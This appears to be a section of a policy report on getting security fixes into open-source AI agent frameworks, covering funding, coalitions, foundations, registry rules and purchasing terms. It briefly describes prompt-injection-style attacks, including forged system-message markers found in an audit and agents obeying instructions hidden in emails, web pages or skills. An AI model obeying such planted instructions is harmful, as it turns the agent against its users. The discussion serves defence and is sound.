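Some public money is specifically for agents, but it pays for new software. The British research funder ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered £100,000 to £3 million for projects that included open-source agents and components for secure dealings between them. Work to clear an existing framework's two-year-old backlog of reports would probably not qualify.

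### Finding flaws or fixing them

Funders often use "security" to cover both audits, which create more work for maintainers, and maintainers' pay, which gives them more hours to work. For example, Alpha-Omega reports that in 2023 it gave the cryptography project OpenSSL $127,000 for eight engineer-weeks of assessment by outside consultants, or about $16,000 per engineer-week, spent mainly on finding problems.

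The most relevant audit for agents covered 25 AI projects, including LangChain, LlamaIndex, AutoGPT and Flowise. Alpha-Omega paid for it, and Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security company Ada Logics, carried it out in late 2024 and early 2025. They spent only four hours reading each project's code by hand, yet found ten flaws specific to AI software. One flaw let an attacker make ordinary text look like a system instruction by typing the markers that separate messages. They also set up fuzz testing for one project and found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

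Many of the projects were badly prepared to receive such findings:

| Practice | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| No published security policy | 16 |
| No automated scan of their own code for security flaws | 19 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| 100 or more vulnerable dependencies | 5 |
| An automatic dependency updater | 11 |

The figures are nearly two years old, and some of the vulnerable dependencies appeared only in example code. But when a project has no security policy, people who find flaws have no obvious way to report them privately, so paying for more discovery there could well add to the list of unfixed flaws.

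Donations from AI companies are mostly in the form of model access. Under Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model for defensive work, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. The credits can help people find flaws and write fixes, but they can't pay for a volunteer to take a day off work to review those fixes.

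Some evidence suggests that paying for people helps. An Alpha-Omega grant helped Drupal, a system for building websites, pay for a resident security engineer, and the project handled 256 AI-assisted advisories in five months, according to Alpha-Omega. That is about 12 a week. At Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours per report, the work would take 24 to 96 hours a week, so one engineer may not be enough for a busy project.

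GitHub's $10,000 looks small beside this. At an assumed $100 an hour, it pays for about two hours of work a week for a year, enough for roughly one report a week at the low end of Robinson's range. For a project with as many reports as OpenClaw, the course is probably worth more than the money. OpenClaw's maintainers finished the course with an incident response plan and a review of their automated build steps.

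Most of the people doing this work still aren't paid for it. The OpenJS Foundation hosts Node.js and other JavaScript projects, and its team for issuing CVEs stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the triage and patching across the JavaScript ecosystem, and that the team wanted to show that taking a break is acceptable. No emergency came up during the break. A funder could have paid for cover during those weeks for less than the cost of another audit.

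### Judging the results

Almost all the published results are the funders' own counts. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) lists 191 new CVEs and more than 600 leaked passwords and keys resolved across the first three sessions, and says that 99 per cent of the third session's projects finished with GitHub's core security features turned on. OpenSSF counts 52 vulnerabilities fixed through its 2025 engagements. None of these counts measures whether users got fixes sooner, and a CVE count can rise because a project has more flaws, better reviewers or a more honest disclosure policy.

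The programmes could test fairly cheaply whether they help projects fix reports faster. GitHub admits projects in batches, so it could compare how quickly its latest graduates fix reports with how quickly projects accepted for the next session fix theirs. Both groups would have wanted to join and passed the same selection, which removes much of the bias in comparing participants with everyone else. Alpha-Omega's quarterly rounds would allow a similar test.

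Support programmes also tend to pick the same popular projects, which limits their coverage. AutoGPT was in the Ada Logics audit, took part in an earlier session of GitHub's fund, and was one of six projects in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot. LangChain has had help from two of these programmes. Each choice is sensible because a fix in a popular framework reaches more people, but together they leave out the plug-ins, dormant forks and one-person MCP servers where a fix is most likely to stall. Help can also create work for maintainers. AutoGPT's left the course with 28 follow-up tasks, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*.

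### What the coalitions add

Akrites is meant to give maintainers one partner in place of many uncoordinated reporters. Its members receive reports, remove duplicates, help prepare fixes and send those fixes to the original projects. Within two months of the launch, Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, had received thousands of reports, about 30 per cent of them duplicates. Merging the duplicates would spare maintainers a lot of irritation, but the other 70 per cent would still need to be checked and any real flaws fixed.

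The founders seem to understand that the bottleneck is getting flaws patched. In the launch announcement, Linux Foundation (2026) quotes the head of Endor Labs, a member company, as saying that fewer than 5 per cent of the thousands of validated flaws found in recent months had been patched. JPMorganChase's security chief wants the effort to measure success by patches deployed rather than patches published. That would be a much better measure than any of the funders' counts. The platform was due to start taking reports in September 2026, so it is too early to judge.

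Akrites has promised to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, publishing fixes itself. A developer on the oss-security mailing list had heard that it would do this to any project that fixed flaws too slowly. Wheeler (2026) replied by quoting the announcement, under which fixes go back to each project's original home on the maintainers' terms.

The stated policy is reasonable for abandoned code, which would otherwise get no fix. But it is hard to decide what counts as abandoned, because from outside, a team on a planned three-week break looks much like one that has given up. Akrites could avoid most disputes by publishing a waiting period and the steps it takes to reach a maintainer before acting.

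Athena, a coalition led by the security company Chainguard, had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects by late June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). It rebuilds affected projects as hardened versions before the flaws become public, so people running those versions are protected early. Users of the ordinary package have to wait for its maintainers to accept the patch and publish a release, and attackers can read about the flaw as soon as it is disclosed.

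IBM and Red Hat openly aim Lightwell at Red Hat's business customers. IBM, Red Hat, Chainguard and NVIDIA all belong to Akrites and also lead their own efforts, and the US government announced another clearing house, Gold Eagle, in July. These groups set out to remove duplicate reports, but maintainers could still receive duplicates from them if they don't share their findings with each other.

### What a foundation controls

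The Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, took over MCP in December 2025. Its governing board decides how to spend the budget and which projects to admit, while MCP's maintainers kept control of the technical direction and daily work. The foundation could therefore pay for a security review of MCP's development kits, but it can't order the maintainers to change how those kits launch local servers. It has the most influence over a project before admission, because it can refuse one that lacks basic safeguards.

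Foundation hosting mainly protects a project against interruptions. If a company loses interest in the project, a neutral owner can keep the name, accounts and release process going while new maintainers take over. A foundation can also provide services that no single project would set up for itself. The OpenJS team can issue CVEs directly, and it published 34 in September 2026, its highest monthly total, even though it closed for a break on the 17th. By contrast, rclone's maintainer waits three or four weeks for each CVE from GitHub. But a shared service can also delay every project that relies on it, since the OpenJS team issued no CVEs during its break.

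The foundation's own survey can't show whether hosting makes projects safer, because Boysel compared projects on a single date and measured who contributes, which is only loosely related to safety. The hosted projects in the comparison were MCP, goose and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. Large companies already backed all three before they joined the foundation. AGENTS.md is also mostly a document, so it has very little code that could contain a flaw.

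Boysel finds that two projects outside the foundation, the coding agent Cline and the framework PydanticAI, have a broad set of contributors and pass all the governance and legal checks. OpenAI's Agents SDK and LiteLLM, a tool for switching between models, each depend on one organisation and fail some of the checks. Good governance evidently doesn't require hosting, and much of the difference between hosted and independent projects probably arises because stronger projects join. A fair test would follow projects for a year before and after they joined, alongside similar projects that stayed independent.

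### The OpenSSF baseline

The checks in Boysel's survey come from the Open Source Project Security Baseline, a list of requirements that OpenSSF first published in February 2025. It has three levels. The first is for every project, the second for projects with at least two maintainers and some regular users, and the third for those with many users. Some of the requirements in the 2025 text are:

| Level | Examples |
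|---|---|
| 1 | Two-factor login for people who can change the code, a published security contact |
| 2 | A disclosure policy with a response time, a private reporting channel, public notices of known flaws, signed releases |
| 3 | A component list with each compiled release, approval of changes by someone other than their author, a stated support period |

Several of these would address failures that have delayed fixes to agent software. A private channel gives people who find a flaw somewhere to report it, and public notices would prevent silent fixes. Many of the 25 projects Ada Logics examined would have struggled to meet even the first level, and none had consistently reviewed every change over a long period.

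The baseline is easy to check because most requirements are visible in a repository, but this also limits it to how maintainers run a project, with almost nothing on how an agent behaves. A framework could meet all three levels with its sandbox off, no approval step and every web page treated as trusted. Boysel's published comparison uses only the governance and legal parts, which have even less to do with the code. An agent supplement might include requirements to document which tools run without approval and to test that a planted instruction can't trigger the dangerous ones.

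### What registry mandates changed

Registries, unlike foundations and funders, can refuse a release. The two largest precedents are two-factor login rules for publishers. In February 2022, GitHub, which owns npm, began requiring two-factor login from maintainers of npm's 100 most depended-on packages. It later extended the rule to packages with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents. PyPI started with its most downloaded projects and has required two-factor login from all publishers since the start of 2024.

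Recommending two-factor login without requiring it had achieved little. In May 2022, only about 6 per cent of npm users had it turned on. During 2023, GitHub made it compulsory for groups of code contributors on its main site, and about 95 per cent of those told to enrol did so. These are different groups, and popular maintainers were probably already more careful than the average npm user. Still, advice and training would probably not close a gap that large.

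Trusted publishing shows what happens when a better method stays optional. Normally a maintainer keeps a secret token that lets a program upload releases, and anyone who steals the token can upload too. With trusted publishing, the process is:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and which automated build may publish the package.
2. When the build runs, the code-hosting service gives it a signed statement of its identity.
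3. The registry checks the statement and issues a credential that expires within minutes.

Trusted publishing leaves no long-lived secret to steal. PyPI has offered it since April 2023, and it accounted for about a fifth of uploads in 2025.

The login mandate also left maintainers open to phishing. In September 2025, an attacker sent an npm maintainer who used two-factor login to a fake login page, collected the password and one-time code, and published malicious versions of packages with billions of weekly downloads. A hardware key would have stopped the attack, because it doesn't work on a site with the wrong address. GitHub later withdrew npm's long-lived "classic" tokens. A mandate can therefore get nearly everyone to adopt a protection within a year or two and still leave people with a weaker version of it, the same loss of fidelity that affects other safety measures.

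The obvious first step for MCP servers and skills is to require phishing-resistant login and trusted publishing for anything distributed as a package. These measures might have stopped the malicious uploads of Microsoft Agent Framework, unless the attacker could also run the project's own build. Registries could also require each skill to declare the files, networks and commands it needs, and refuse updates that add to that list without fresh consent.

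These rules would miss a good deal:

- An honest publisher can log in securely and upload code with a serious flaw.
- A malicious publisher can do the same with a skill that contains harmful instructions.
- The operator of a remote MCP server can replace its program without uploading anything to a registry.
- A publisher that one registry refuses can use another.

The registry itself can also fail. On 23 November 2026, an attacker ran commands on the web servers of Hex.pm, the registry for the Elixir and Erlang languages, by sending data that the servers processed before checking who had sent it. No login rule for publishers could have prevented this. *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the Hex team found the packages unchanged, but that the attacker may have read password hashes and the secrets behind users' two-factor codes. Small registries for skills would need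 money for their own security before anyone relied on their rules. Funders have some experience with registry security, since Alpha-Omega helped the Rust Foundation introduce trusted publishing.

### Standards and purchasing

Buyers who want a safe agent first have to define "safe", and official standards for agents are at an early stage. In August 2025, the US standards agency NIST proposed adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for evidence on agent security in January 2026 and announced an agent standards initiative in February. In Europe, the standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025, based on 13 principles. The Cyber Resilience Act's harmonised standards will matter more to sellers because they carry legal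 weight.

Most such standards bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them. Large customers can do that at once. Three terms would cover much of what goes wrong between a fix and its users:

| Contract term | Example | How a seller could comply and still leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | The agent arrives with its sandbox on and asks before risky actions | Urge users to turn both off during set-up |
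| Update period | Critical fixes arrive within 14 days of the component's fixed release | Patch a private copy and leave the original project alone |
| Component list | Each release lists its packages, models, skills and MCP servers | List outdated parts accurately |

The starting date in the second term matters a great deal because the seller can delay the deadline if the 14 days begin only when it finishes its own patch. In the earlier example of a pinned library, the operator got the fix after 68 days. If the contract had counted from the library's release, the customer would have had the fix after at most 21 days, assuming the operator still took a week to install it.

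To meet that deadline, the seller would have had to override the pin or patch its own copy of the framework instead of waiting for the maintainers. Its customers would have been safe in March, while a hobbyist using the same framework would have had to wait until at least 8 April. Someone who downloads OpenClaw for free has no contract with a seller, and so no deadline to enforce.

Hobbyists benefit when changing the shared version costs the seller less than maintaining a separate one. A customer can encourage this by requiring the seller to submit fixes and safer defaults to the original project, with tests and in a form that fits its current version. The maintainers can still refuse a default that suits a bank but annoys everyone else. Ordinary purchasing rules don't prevent the worst outcome for home users, which is a paid edition with the sandbox on and a free one with it off.

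Government purchasing has the most influence, but its rules can change quickly. From 2022, US agencies had to get signed statements from software suppliers confirming that the suppliers followed secure development practices. The policy exempted open-source software that agencies downloaded for free. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the requirement and left agencies to set their own. Suppliers that had invested in meeting one federal rule then had to ask each agency what it required. The signed statements were also fairly weak evidence of security, because a supplier can follow good practices and still ship an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email. A buyer could learn more by testing the product with a few such instructions before paying for it.

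### Matching levers to delays

| Lever | Who acts | Delay or loss it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for maintainers' time | Alpha-Omega, governments, companies | Time to acceptance and release | Modest: individual cases such as Drupal | Small projects rarely receive it |
| Audits and model credits | Funders and AI companies | Time before anyone finds a flaw | Good for finding flaws, weak for fixing them | Longer queues for maintainers |
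| Shared response teams | Akrites and other coalitions | Duplicate reports, fixes for abandoned packages | Too early to tell | Overlapping coalitions |
| Foundation hosting | Agentic AI Foundation | Interruptions when a company or maintainer leaves | Weak: stronger projects may be the ones that join | No control over technical decisions |
| Security baseline | Maintainers, with checks by foundations or buyers | Reports with nowhere to go, silent fixes | Little on results | Says almost nothing about agent behaviour |
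| Registry mandates | npm, PyPI and MCP or skill registries | Malicious releases from stolen accounts | Strong on adoption, weaker on attacks prevented | Remote servers and flawed or malicious code |
| Purchasing terms and standards | Large customers, NIST and ETSI | Slow downstream uptake, protection lost through unsafe defaults | Little for agents so far | Hobbyists and private fixes |
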